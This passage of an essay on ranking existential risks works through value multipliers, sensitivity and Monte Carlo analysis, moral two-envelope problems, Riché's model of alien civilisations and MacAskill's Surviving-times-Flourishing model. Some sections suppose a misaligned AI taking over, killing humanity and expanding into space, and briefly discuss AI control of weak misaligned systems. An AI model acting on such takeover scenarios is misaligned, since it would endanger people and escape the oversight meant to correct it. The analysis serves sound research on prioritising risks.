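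The reason is that a multiplier lies between 0 and 1 as long as successors do no harm on balance and replace no more than the value lost. Suppose one risk is n times as likely as another. The less likely risk can't have a multiplier above 1, so it ranks first only if the more likely risk's multiplier is below 1/n, which means that risk's replacement share, x, is above 1 − 1/n. The table applies this rule to Ord's probabilities.

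| Likelier risk | Less likely risk | Ratio of probabilities | x above which the order could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Engineered pandemics | 3 | 0.67 |
| Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | 33 | 0.97 |
| AI | Nuclear war | 100 | 0.99 |
| AI | Supervolcanic eruption | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| AI | Asteroid or comet impact | 100,000 | 0.99999 |

Ryan Greenblatt's range of 0.10 to 0.30 for the value of an AI-run future is far below all of these thresholds. Matthew Barnett's estimate of about 1, on total utilitarian grounds, could exceed all of them.

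Some estimates of how readily a later species or aliens would replace humanity exceed 0.97. Even at those values, the pandemic would probably keep most of its lead over nuclear war, because the same successors could follow a nuclear war that killed everyone, which would lower nuclear war's multiplier too.

The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* makes a similar argument without multipliers. "P(doom)" commonly means the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The post argues that any value above 1% makes AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other causes all seem to fall below 1%. A more precise estimate between 1% and 99% would therefore hardly change anyone's priorities.

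With Ord's figure for pandemics and multipliers of 0.90 for AI and 0.64 for the pandemic, AI ranks first only if its probability is above 2.4%, so 1% is not enough. One commenter objected that people disagree even about the order of magnitude, and about whether a given figure covers the next 10 years or the next 80. Another, who works on setting priorities, would rather have a precise and credible value than billions of dollars for reducing risk. A government deciding how long to delay an AI system for safety tests needs to know how large the danger is, even if AI is certain to stay first in the ranking.

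### How strongly the multiplier reacts

Since m = 1 − x, a percentage change in the replacement share produces the following change in the multiplier:

% change in m = −x / (1 − x) × % change in x

| x | m | Effect on m of a 1% rise in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.11% |
| 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.56% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −99% |

In the simplest case x is the product of the successor inputs r, d and q, so a 1% change in any one of them changes x by 1%. A 1% change in a catastrophe's probability always changes its score by 1%. The score is therefore more sensitive to the probability than to the successor inputs when x is below 0.5, and less sensitive when x is above 0.5.

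The break-even values for the first two risks also follow from the formula. The pandemic's score had to rise by 5.5% to break even. Each 1% fall in r raises the score by 0.56%, so r had to fall by 9.7%. The takeover's x is only 0.10, so lowering its score by about 5% required a 47% change in its quality ratio.

A 47% rise takes q only from 0.10 to 0.147, which is well within Greenblatt's range. The formula shows how much an error of a given size changes a score, but not how large the errors are likely to be, and they are far larger for some inputs than for others. In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, answers to a broadly worded question about AI catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%, a 19-fold difference. By contrast, moving q from 0 to 0.5 only halves the takeover's score.

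If successors can do harm, the multiplier has no upper limit, so no lead in probability guarantees a higher rank. With Ord's 10% and a multiplier of 0.90, the AI takeover scores 0.09. A tyranny with a probability of only 0.1% would score more if its multiplier were above 90. If the tyranny had all the baseline's time and resources, its future would have to be about 89 times as bad as the baseline is good. The ranking could depend on such a future even though most people would call it very unlikely, because a 1% chance that the tyranny would be 10,000 times as bad adds 100 to its average multiplier, and nobody can measure that chance.

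### Replacing single numbers with distributions

A probability distribution shows how likely each possible value of an input is. For example, suppose the AI systems' quality ratio, q, is 0 with 80% probability and 0.5 with 20% probability. Its mean is still 0.1, so the takeover's mean score stays at 0.0270, ahead of the pandemic's 0.0256. But in the 20% of cases where q is 0.5, the takeover scores 0.015 and the pandemic ranks higher.

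Someone who wants to maximise expected value and has to rank the risks today should use the means. The 20% is the probability that learning the true value of q would change the order, so it would be misleading to describe the takeover's lead as settled.

Means are enough only if the inputs are independent. Suppose the probability of a takeover is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. The means are the familiar 3% and 0.1. If misaligned goals make a takeover both likelier and worse, the 5% probability goes with a q of 0, and the mean score is

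0.5 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.029

The correlation could also have the opposite sign. A broad definition of takeover includes gradual transfers of power to fairly benign systems, which makes takeover more likely but less bad. If the 5% is paired with a q of 0.2, the mean score is 0.025, just below the pandemic's, so the correlation alone reverses the ranking.

When many inputs are uncertain, a computer can vary them together using Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, calculates every risk's score, records the ranking and repeats this thousands of times. Health economists often use such simulations alongside one-at-a-time tests. *Achieving malaria testing and treatment targets for children under five in Mozambique*, for example, describes moving each input alone from its lowest to its highest value, then varying all of them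 together 10,000 times.

To apply this to the three risks, let r for the pandemic be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the tyranny's q any value from −1 to 0. The AI systems' q is 0 or 0.5, as before. All the means match the original example. With enough draws, the results approach these figures:

| | Mean score | Range of scores | Share of draws in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
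| Permanent tyranny | 0.0300 | 0.020 to 0.040 | 46% |
| AI takeover | 0.0270 | 0.015 or 0.030 | 26% |
| Pandemic extinction | 0.0256 | 0.011 to 0.040 | 28% |

The takeover has a higher mean score than the pandemic but ranks first slightly less often. Its score never exceeds 0.030, whereas the pandemic's can reach 0.040 if no later species would evolve. The share of first places doesn't measure how far ahead a risk is, so it can't replace the mean score. It is more useful as a warning that no risk in this example ranks first in even half the cases.

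### A simulation with real estimates

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap between means and shares. It used 32,000 draws to compare AGI safety research with research on resilient foods, which people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. One version of the model included answers from a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and the other used inputs chosen by Sandberg.

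In the survey version, the last dollar of a $100 million programme on resilient foods was on average 6 times as cost-effective as AGI safety, and it was more cost-effective in 84% of draws. In Sandberg's version, it was on average only 4 times as cost-effective, but it was more cost-effective in 93% of draws. The survey version has the higher average because it covers a much wider range of possibilities, and a few very high draws pull up its mean.

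This model also takes as an input the fraction of humanity's long-term potential that each disaster would destroy, which is close to a relative importance multiplier. The table shows the mean fraction multiplied by the mean yearly probability for two disasters: a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and a loss of about 10% of the world's food production.

| | Yearly probability | Fraction of long-term potential lost | Product |
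|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, survey version | 0.6% | 42% | 0.25% |
| 10% food loss, survey version | 3% | 13% | 0.39% |
| Nuclear war, Sandberg's version | 0.5% | 7% | 0.035% |
| 10% food loss, Sandberg's version | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The food loss ranks above nuclear war in the survey version, but in Sandberg's version it scores about 130 times less. Most of the difference comes from the food loss multiplier, which is more than 400 times as high in the survey version. Civilisation would probably recover from such a shock, so the replacement share is close to 1, where the multiplier is most sensitive to small changes in the share. The share is 0.87 in the survey version and 0.9997 in Sandberg's.

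The survey answers are weak evidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers replied, and four of those were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and promotes resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues, who also have ties to that field, acknowledge that this could bias the results in favour of resilient foods. They also think the largest uncertainties lie outside the model, because nobody can reliably predict how an action will affect the distant future.

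A simulation varies the inputs but usually keeps the same formula. Hanea, who evaluated the study for the Unjournal, a project that publishes reviews of research, noted that the study had apparently not tested whether a different model structure would change the result (*Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). Multipliers also depend on the formula. If value levels off quickly as welfare grows, the pandemic can overtake the AI takeover even though every estimate of r, d and q stays the same. A simulation can allow for this by also drawing the formula at random, but someone then has to decide how probable each formula is. More draws correct neither errors in the distributions nor the tendency of estimation error to inflate the highest score.

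### Which uncertainty matters most

Variance-based sensitivity indices measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of a result. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. As Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, explain, the first-order Sobol' index of an input X for a result Y is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | X] is the average result once X is known. If the inputs are independent, S is the fraction of the variance due to X alone. The total index also includes interactions between X and other inputs. It is the average fraction of the variance that would remain if everything except X were known.

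Suppose r and q for a later species are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently, and d is 1. The replacement share is 1 only if both r and q are 1, because a species that never evolves creates nothing however good its values would have been. The first-order indices of r and q are one third each. The remaining third comes from their interaction, so each has a total index of two thirds.

These figures no longer measure each input's importance when the inputs are correlated. If r and q are always equal, learning either one reveals the replacement share exactly, so both first-order indices are 100%. But both total indices are 0, because once one input is known, the other adds no information.

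Shapley effects avoid this contradiction. They come from a method in game theory for dividing a gain fairly among partners. An input's Shapley effect is the fraction of the variance removed by learning that input, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be learned one by one. In the example with r and q, each gets 50%, whether they are independent or always equal. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%, so Iooss and Prieur recommend them for ranking correlated inputs.

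*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects can give a large share to an input that plays no part in the formula, just because it is correlated with one that does. They are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if somebody changed that input alone.

The inputs to comparisons of existential risks are often correlated. For example, how easily intelligence evolves affects both the pandemic's multiplier and the probability of an AI takeover, so sampling these inputs independently misses many of the cases in which AI ranks far above the pandemic.

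The order of two risks depends on the difference between their scores, so that difference is the result to analyse. In the simulation of the three risks, uncertainty about r accounts for 66% of the variance in the difference between the takeover's score and the pandemic's, and uncertainty about the AI systems' q accounts for 34%. Learning how easily intelligence evolves would therefore reduce the uncertainty about this difference more than learning what AI systems would value, at least with these invented distributions.

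An input that accounts for a large share of the variance may not affect the order. If one risk is always far ahead, its probability can account for nearly all the variance without changing which risk comes first. Iooss and Prieur call the search for inputs that push a result into a particular region "factors mapping". Here the region would be the cases in which the pandemic scores higher. A simple way to study it is to assign 1 to those draws and 0 to the rest, then calculate the indices for that 0-or-1 value.

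### When the choice of unit reverses a ranking

People often compare two catastrophes by asking how many times as bad one is as the other. Suppose an AI takeover is equally likely to be three times as bad as extinction or one third as bad. The average ratio of takeover to extinction is (3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1.67, so the takeover seems worse. But the average ratio of extinction to takeover is also 1.67, so which catastrophe seems worse depends on which one is the numerator.

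The ratios don't show how large the losses are in each case. All three rows of the next table fit the description above, with multipliers in place of ratios.

| What is known | Takeover and extinction, case 1 | Takeover and extinction, case 2 | Mean multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction's multiplier is 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
| The takeover's multiplier is 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
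| One is 0.9 and the other 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 |

This is a version of the two-envelope problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and a person who picks one may swap it for the other. If the chosen envelope contains an amount A, the other seems equally likely to contain 2A or A/2, an average of 1.25A, so swapping looks profitable. But by the same reasoning, swapping back looks profitable too. If the amounts are $10 and $20, swapping gains $10 or loses $10 with equal probability. The mistake is to treat A as a fixed unit when it stands for $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

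*Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a forum post about charity, gives a more extreme example, using "multiplier" to mean the ratio between the values of two options. Two programmes are each equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000 units per dollar, independently of each other. The average ratio of the second to the first is 250.5, although the average difference between them is zero. Average ratios are a safe way to compare options only if the value of the option in the denominator is fixed.

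The quality ratio can cause the same mistake. If a successor is equally likely to create twice or half as much value as humans would, the mean of q is 1.25. If the successor also had all the baseline's time and resources, its multiplier would be −0.25, and replacing humanity would look like an improvement. But if the successor's value is the unit, replacing the successor with humans looks like an improvement. The mean of 1.25 is correct only if the human future has the same value in both cases.

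The baseline is set to 1 by definition, but its actual value may vary between cases. Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1,000. The takeover has a multiplier of 0.9 in the small future and 0.3 in the large one, while extinction has 0.3 in the small future and 0.9 in the large one. Both multipliers average 0.6, but the takeover destroys 9 or 300, an average of 154.5, and extinction destroys 3 or 900, an average of 451.5. The correct multiplier is the expected loss divided by the expected baseline value, which is 0.31 for the takeover and 0.89 for extinction. A simulation should therefore average the losses and the baseline values separately before dividing.

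### When the uncertainty is about values

Comparing expected losses in a common unit solves the problem when we are uncertain about facts. In *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering), Brian Tomasik argues that this fails when we are uncertain about values. In his example, someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. He assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, though he acknowledges that this figure is outdated. If every individual counts equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. If individuals count in proportion to their neurons, it is half as good. If both views are equally likely, whichever option is not used as the unit seems 1.25 times as good as the other, so the ranking depends on the choice of unit.

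Two moral views have no common unit, whereas two predictions about how much pleasure elephants feel could both be measured against a fixed amount of human pleasure. Multiplying every value in one moral view by 1,000 doesn't change how that view ranks the options, but it makes that view dominate any average. In a variant where the choice is to create one happy human or two happy elephants, the average value is 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human. After Tomasik multiplies the values of the neuron-based view by 1,000, the averages are 251 for the elephants and 500.5 for the human, so creating the human ranks higher.

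Holden Karnofsky described the same difficulty in a 2018 essay for Open Philanthropy. Suppose a chicken matters either at least 1% as much as a human or not at all. If we fix a human's value at 1, even a 10% probability of the first view gives chickens a substantial average weight. If we instead fix a chicken's value at 1, a human is worth at most 100 on the first view and an astronomical amount on the second, so the second view dominates the average. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to fix the human's value but knew of no clear principle for doing so.

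The three risks show how this can affect existential catastrophes. The example uses the happiness and suffering assigned to each future in the comparison of suffering-focused views. Someone might think it equally likely that suffering counts the same as happiness or ten times as much. We could give a unit of happiness the same value on both views, which makes suffering worse on the second, or give a unit of suffering the same value on both, which makes happiness matter less on the second. The table gives the loss if each catastrophe happens, and a negative loss is an improvement.

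| | Equal weight | Suffering ×10, happiness as the unit | Suffering ×10, suffering as the unit | Average, happiness as the unit | Average, suffering as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic extinction | 12.8 | −28.6 | −2.9 | −7.9 | 5.0 |
| AI takeover | 18.0 | −36.0 | −3.6 | −9.0 | 7.2 |
| Permanent tyranny | 30.0 | 120.0 | 12.0 | 75.0 | 21.0 |

If the unit is happiness, the pandemic and the takeover both look like improvements, and the pandemic is the worse of the two. If the unit is suffering, both are losses and the takeover is worse. If the two events were equally likely, their order would depend on the choice of unit, which neither moral view determines.

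### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to use human experience as the unit. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) defends this for Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different animals can suffer. People know how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning more about neurons doesn't change that. So discovering that chickens feel more than expected should raise the value of chickens' welfare without changing the value of human welfare. Shiller assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, which turns most of the remaining uncertainty into a question of fact.

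Michael St. Jules makes a similar case in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, but finds that the problem also arises when comparing one person's experiences. Someone may think that a given pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as a given frustrated desire. Each then seems 1.25 times as important as the other. St. Jules also finds the argument less convincing for comparing total utilitarianism with views that count only particular people, because these views may base value on different things. This limits the argument's use for existential risk, where such disagreements have some of the largest effects on the ranking.

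Several commenters objected that other beings could use the same argument in reverse. In one example, a human and an alien each guess that the other has a 25% chance of having a tenth as many neurons, a 50% chance of having the same number, and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. Each therefore expects the other to have, on average, about 3 times as many neurons. If value depends on neurons, each should sacrifice a friend to save a stranger of the other species, although their situations are symmetrical.

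Lukas Finnveden added that a person who had forgotten what pleasure and pain feel like would be indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien, so they would switch from the alien to the human if paid a penny. After feeling something again and adopting human experience as the unit, the same person would pay two pennies to switch back, predictably ending up a penny worse off. Shiller replied that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each knows only their own experiences directly. He also doubted that anyone could coherently expect alien experience to be equally likely to be half or twice as intense as human experience, however intense human experience turned out to be. If human experience were near the top of the plausible range, "twice as intense" should become less likely.

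Shiller's other remedy is to compare moral views through a judgement they share. If one view values only pleasure and the absence of pain, and another agrees about those for the same reasons but also values personal autonomy, pleasure can serve as the common unit. This works for closely related views, but it doesn't settle the example of the three risks. Both views in that example care about happiness and suffering, and the result reverses depending on which of the two we choose as the point of agreement.

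The zero-one rule gives each view's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best outcome a value of 1. In Tomasik's elephant example, this produces an exact tie. But a total view has no best outcome if welfare can grow without limit, so the rule requires an arbitrary ceiling. It also tends to favour views whose goals are easy to achieve. Tomasik points out that someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals would probably have to act selfishly, because one person can come much closer to their own best outcome than to the best outcome for all animals.

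Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, in which factions representing different views bargain over resources. Karnofsky similarly favoured dividing Open Philanthropy's money among different worldviews and allocating each share by that worldview's standards. Neither approach needs a common unit, but someone still has to decide how much influence each view gets. Both approaches produce a separate ranking of risks for each view.

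Those rankings may still agree in part. In the example, the tyranny causes the largest loss whether suffering counts equally or ten times as much, so if the catastrophes are equally likely, it ranks first whatever unit or weights we choose. Only the order of the pandemic and the takeover differs between the rankings.

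## From ranking risks to ranking the work that reduces them

A risk's score shows how much value is at stake. A donor also needs to know how much of that value another $10 million would save. If the money would make a catastrophe less likely, then

gain = fall in probability × multiplier

If the money would make the aftermath better, then

gain = probability × fall in multiplier

Working on the risk with the largest score can be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce that risk, or if other people are already doing the most useful work on it.

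Donors often use three factors to estimate the gain. Scale is the value of solving the whole problem, which for a catastrophe is its score. Neglectedness is the percentage by which a given sum would increase current spending, so it is higher when people spend less on the problem now. Tractability is the share of the problem that each 1% increase in spending would solve.

The table applies this to the three invented risks, with equally invented figures for spending and tractability.

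| | Score | Current spending | Increase from $10 million | Risk removed per 1% increase | Gain, in millionths of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent tyranny | 0.0300 | $50 million | 20% | 0.002% | 12 |
| AI takeover | 0.0270 | $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 27 |
| Pandemic extinction | 0.0256 | $500 million | 2% | 0.1% | 51 |

Ranking the three risks by the gains from extra spending reverses the order of their scores. Tyranny is by far the most neglected, but it comes last because extra spending on it achieves so little.

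The same $10 million might do more by improving what happens after a takeover. If it raised the AI systems' quality ratio from 0.100 to 0.102, the multiplier would fall by 0.002 and the gain would be 0.03 × 0.002, or 60 millionths.

### If aliens would use the space

Maxime Riché modelled how alien civilisations affect these gains in a post of 20 March 2025 for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. He assumed that if no civilisation from Earth expands into space, alien civilisations will create 75% of the value that one from Earth would have created. He got this figure by multiplying his estimate that they would recover 84% of the resources by his guess that they would create 90% as much value from them.

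The 90% is deliberately cautious, since Riché's best guess was 95–99%. But he was very unsure, and his 80% confidence interval ran from 25% to 200%. At the ends of that interval, the replacement share would be 0.21 or 1.68, and the multiplier for an extinction that leaves no successor on Earth would be 0.79 or −0.68.

Let G be the probability that a civilisation from Earth expands, whether humans or AI systems run it. Let A be the probability that this civilisation is aligned, given that it expands. The model has three outcomes:

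- An aligned civilisation expands. The probability is G × A and the value is 1.
- A misaligned AI expands. The probability is G × (1 − A) and the value is 0.
- Nobody from Earth expands. The probability is 1 − G, and other civilisations create an expected value of C.

The expected value of the future is therefore

U = G × A + (1 − G) × C

An expanding civilisation from Earth is worth A on average, so C = 0.75 × A. Riché holds C fixed when work on Earth changes A, because aligning our AI doesn't change what aliens do.

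In his optimistic scenario, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. A civilisation from Earth always expands if AI is aligned, and expands half the time if AI is misaligned. This gives G = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, A = 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 and C = 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5.

Work on any of these risks shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The gain per unit of probability shifted is the difference in value between the two outcomes.

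- Preventing nuclear or biological extinction replaces a future worth C with one worth A on average. The gain is A − C = 0.17, compared with 0.67 if others would create nothing.
- Aligning an AI that is going to expand replaces a future worth 0 with one worth 1, so the gain is 1.
- Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding replaces a future worth 0 with one worth C. The gain is 0.5, compared with 0 if others would create nothing. Riché calls this "Plan B".
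- Current AI safety work, he assumes, puts half its effort into making expansion more likely and half into making it aligned. The gain is the average of 0.17 and 1, which is 0.58.

These figures assume that changing a probability by one percentage point takes the same amount of work whatever the starting probability. Riché thinks it more realistic that a given amount of work changes the log-odds of any probability by the same amount. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this assumption, the work that raises a probability from 50% to 52.5% would raise a probability of 1% only to about 1.1%. For small changes, the effect on p is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%.

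In the optimistic scenario, the gain from extinction work is 0.17 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.031 and the gain from alignment work is 1 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.222, so extinction work is worth 14% as much as alignment work. The table gives the value of each kind of work as a percentage of the best option. In the pessimistic scenario, AI has only a 1% chance of being aligned.

| | Optimistic, others create nothing | Optimistic, others supply 0.75 | Pessimistic, others create nothing | Pessimistic, others supply 0.75 |
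|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear or biological extinction | 56% | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| Keeping misaligned AI from expanding | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19% |
| Aligning AI that will expand | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Current AI safety work | 78% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

Accounting for alien civilisations therefore reduces the value of preventing extinction to a quarter of what it was and turns Plan B from worthless into a serious option. This could affect funding. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI.

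The exact percentages depend on a questionable scaling. Before introducing log-odds, Riché rescaled alignment and Plan B so that one unit of each meant one point of overall probability. He kept that scaling afterwards, although it no longer fits. The chance of alignment matters only if a civilisation expands (75% probability), and Plan B matters only if AI is misaligned (50%). If equal work changes all the log-odds equally, the gains from alignment and Plan B should be multiplied by those probabilities. With that correction, extinction work in the optimistic scenario falls from 75% to 19% of the best option, and Plan B rises from 0% to 38%. Both changes are in the same direction as under the original scaling.

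A more important assumption is that alien futures go wrong as often as ours, which follows from setting C at 0.75 × A. In the pessimistic scenario, a civilisation from Earth that expands has only a 2% chance of being aligned, and the model gives aliens similar odds. If aliens instead do much better and C stays at 0.5, preventing extinction has a gain of 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48, because it usually replaces a fairly good alien future with a worthless AI. If aliens nearly always lose control of their AI and humans do not, C is close to 0 and work to prevent extinction keeps its full value.

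The case for Plan B also depends on the misaligned AI's future being nearly worthless. If that future and misaligned AI systems built by aliens are each worth q, Plan B does harm in the optimistic scenario when q is above 0.67. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 0.1–0.3 is well below 0.67, but Matthew Barnett's estimate of about 1 is above it.

Keeping such an AI on Earth may be possible. Riché argues that destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and then surviving without it, so the first AI able to destroy humanity might not survive afterwards. Developers may also train systems not to care about their own survival. He suggests first training every AI towards the values people would want a misaligned one to have, then changing those values if alignment succeeds. This requires enough control over training to choose the values of a system whose training has gone wrong.

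The model gives a reason to doubt some existing safety work. AI control, which tries to stop misaligned systems from causing harm, mainly targets early and fairly weak systems. These are also the least likely to reach space after killing everyone. If control helps humanity survive a weak AI, but humanity then loses to a stronger one that expands into space, control has made the outcome worse by the model's standards. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make control harmful overall.

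### Surviving and flourishing

Risk scores also leave out any improvement to the baseline itself. If humanity avoids every catastrophe but uses the future badly, no risk on the list records the loss. A model by MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, written with Phil Trammell, includes it by multiplying two numbers:

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that no event by 2100 makes a nearly worthless future almost certain. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of the futures someone thinks possible, and "nearly worthless" as within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The model assumes that nobody can now affect the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance therefore multiplies the value of every option equally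 and cancels out when options are compared.

His example sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all survival risk would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all survival risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

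With the baseline set at 1, removing the risk gains 0.2 and perfecting the future gains 7.2. The second gain can exceed the baseline because the baseline is only a tenth of what is possible.

The ratio of 36 compares solving the same share of each problem. Other ways of defining equal progress give smaller ratios.

| Equal progress means | Gain from Surviving | Gain from Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
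| Solving all of each problem | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| Raising each number by one percentage point | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 8 |
| Increasing the log-odds of each by 0.01 | 0.016 points | 0.072 points | 4.5 |

The last row uses Riché's tractability assumption and treats Flourishing as the probability of an ideal future. Flourishing is still ahead, but by a factor of 4.5 rather than 36.

Alien civilisations could widen the gap again. If they replaced 75% of the value lost to extinction, and every survival risk were a risk of extinction that left space open to them, solving survival would gain only 0.5 points and the ratio would be 144. But AI makes up much of the survival risk in most published estimates, and an expanding AI would keep aliens out of that space.

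### Where the 10% comes from

The ratio depends heavily on the two starting values. It equals the odds of Surviving divided by the odds of Flourishing, so it's 1.9 if Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, 361 if they are 95% and 5%, and 9,801 if they are 99% and 1%. MacAskill considers this whole range reasonable, leans towards the higher end and settles on about 100.

A reader of MacAskill's essays objected that nobody who had studied AI closely could put the chance of disaster below 10%. MacAskill replied that his example already assumes 20%. With Flourishing at 10%, the ratio falls from 9 at a survival risk of 50% to 2.25 at 80%, but it stays above 1 as long as the risk is below 90%.

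Doubts about the 10% are more damaging. That figure comes from two companion essays, *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise*, which argue that humanity would probably fall far short of the best future even if it survived. MacAskill compares people today with medieval peasants who imagined a land of endless food and youth. Rich countries now come close to that dream but are far from perfect, and a future that seems ideal to us could likewise miss most of what is possible.

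This comparison shows that people can fail to imagine better worlds, but not that the shortfall is 90%. The same reader thought that solving alignment would probably bring nearly optimal flourishing, because most people would choose a good future given enough time to think. The reader conceded that this was just one theory of how the future might go. If Flourishing is 90% and Surviving is 80%, the ratio is 0.44, and survival becomes the larger problem.

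Another difficulty is that Flourishing and survival risk may be related. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a survival risk of 2%, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a survival risk of 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 95% of catastrophes happen in the badly run world. Preventing a catastrophe then saves a future worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average. Removing all the survival risk gains 0.38 percentage points, instead of the 2 it would gain if the two numbers were unrelated.

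MacAskill mentions a reason for the opposite correlation. If computers can in principle produce far more intelligence from the same hardware, AI may become dangerous sooner and the best futures may contain more value. He finds this reason less convincing because nobody knows how strong either link is.

### Can anyone improve the distant future?

MacAskill expects Flourishing to be 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use distant galaxies well, but most people want to live and will spend heavily on safety once they recognise a danger. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies.

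MacAskill also thinks work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and says that if the argument fails, this is probably why. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, but legal rights for AI systems or rules for settling space require governments to agree, possibly against their citizens' interests. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has advanced much further, so early answers may be irrelevant. The work may also take years to achieve anything, and he thinks it looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

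His main reply is that research on AI takeover and engineered pandemics seemed just as hopeless a decade ago, when he was sceptical himself. Years of research and new organisations then created dozens of places to work or donate. Work on flourishing could develop the same way, starting with small versions of its problems, such as which values to give today's AI systems and who may mine asteroids.

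The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because both fields try to prevent disasters that nearly everyone wants to avoid, while work on Flourishing often has to persuade people to care about something new. A growing number of organisations also shows only that a field can absorb money, which doesn't establish that it has changed the future.

MacAskill adds that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of about 100. Suppose doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%, so 10% progress takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. He argues that few problems are that hard unless they are impossible or nobody has a plan for them. But critics of work on the distant future say it lacks such a plan.

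He concludes that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out and that Flourishing deserves at least comparable priority, but his numbers imply a much higher priority. If Flourishing has 100 times the scale, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable, extra work on it would be 10 to 1,000 times as valuable. It would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable for the two to be equal. The case for comparable priority can therefore hold even if his estimates contain large errors, but it fails if nobody can predictably improve the distant future at all.

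### The 2025 debate week

Users of the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, debated this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. In *Announcing*, the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2025), framed the question as whether the next available person or funder should reduce the chance of "our" extinction rather than increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett included "on the margin" in the wording so that voters would have to consider tractability. Voters placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could attach a comment and move their avatars later. MacAskill and four other guests answered questions in a written symposium.

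About 80 people left comments that showed their votes. Roughly 50 leaned towards disagreeing, which meant favouring work on the value of the future, and about 30 leaned towards agreeing. Those who chose to comment may not represent everyone who voted.

People often favoured work on extinction because it seemed more tractable. In the comments Tremlett (2025) collected in *Discussion Thread*, Buck Shlegeris said that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Nick Laing asked for an example of work from 20 years ago that aimed at the distant future and still mattered. Tremlett worried that the futures people admired a century ago would seem bad today, and that current ideals might seem just as bad later.

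On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that almost everyone has a reason to prevent extinction, while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. Others expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, or thought extinction too unlikely to deserve priority. Fin Moorhouse put the probability of extinction this century at far below 1%.

Moorhouse's figure is so low because "our" referred to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI systems. By this definition, an AI that killed every human and then built a civilisation would not have caused extinction. MacAskill pointed out in a clarification for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, even if its purpose was to stop AI from killing everyone. He expected few people who understood the question to agree with the statement.

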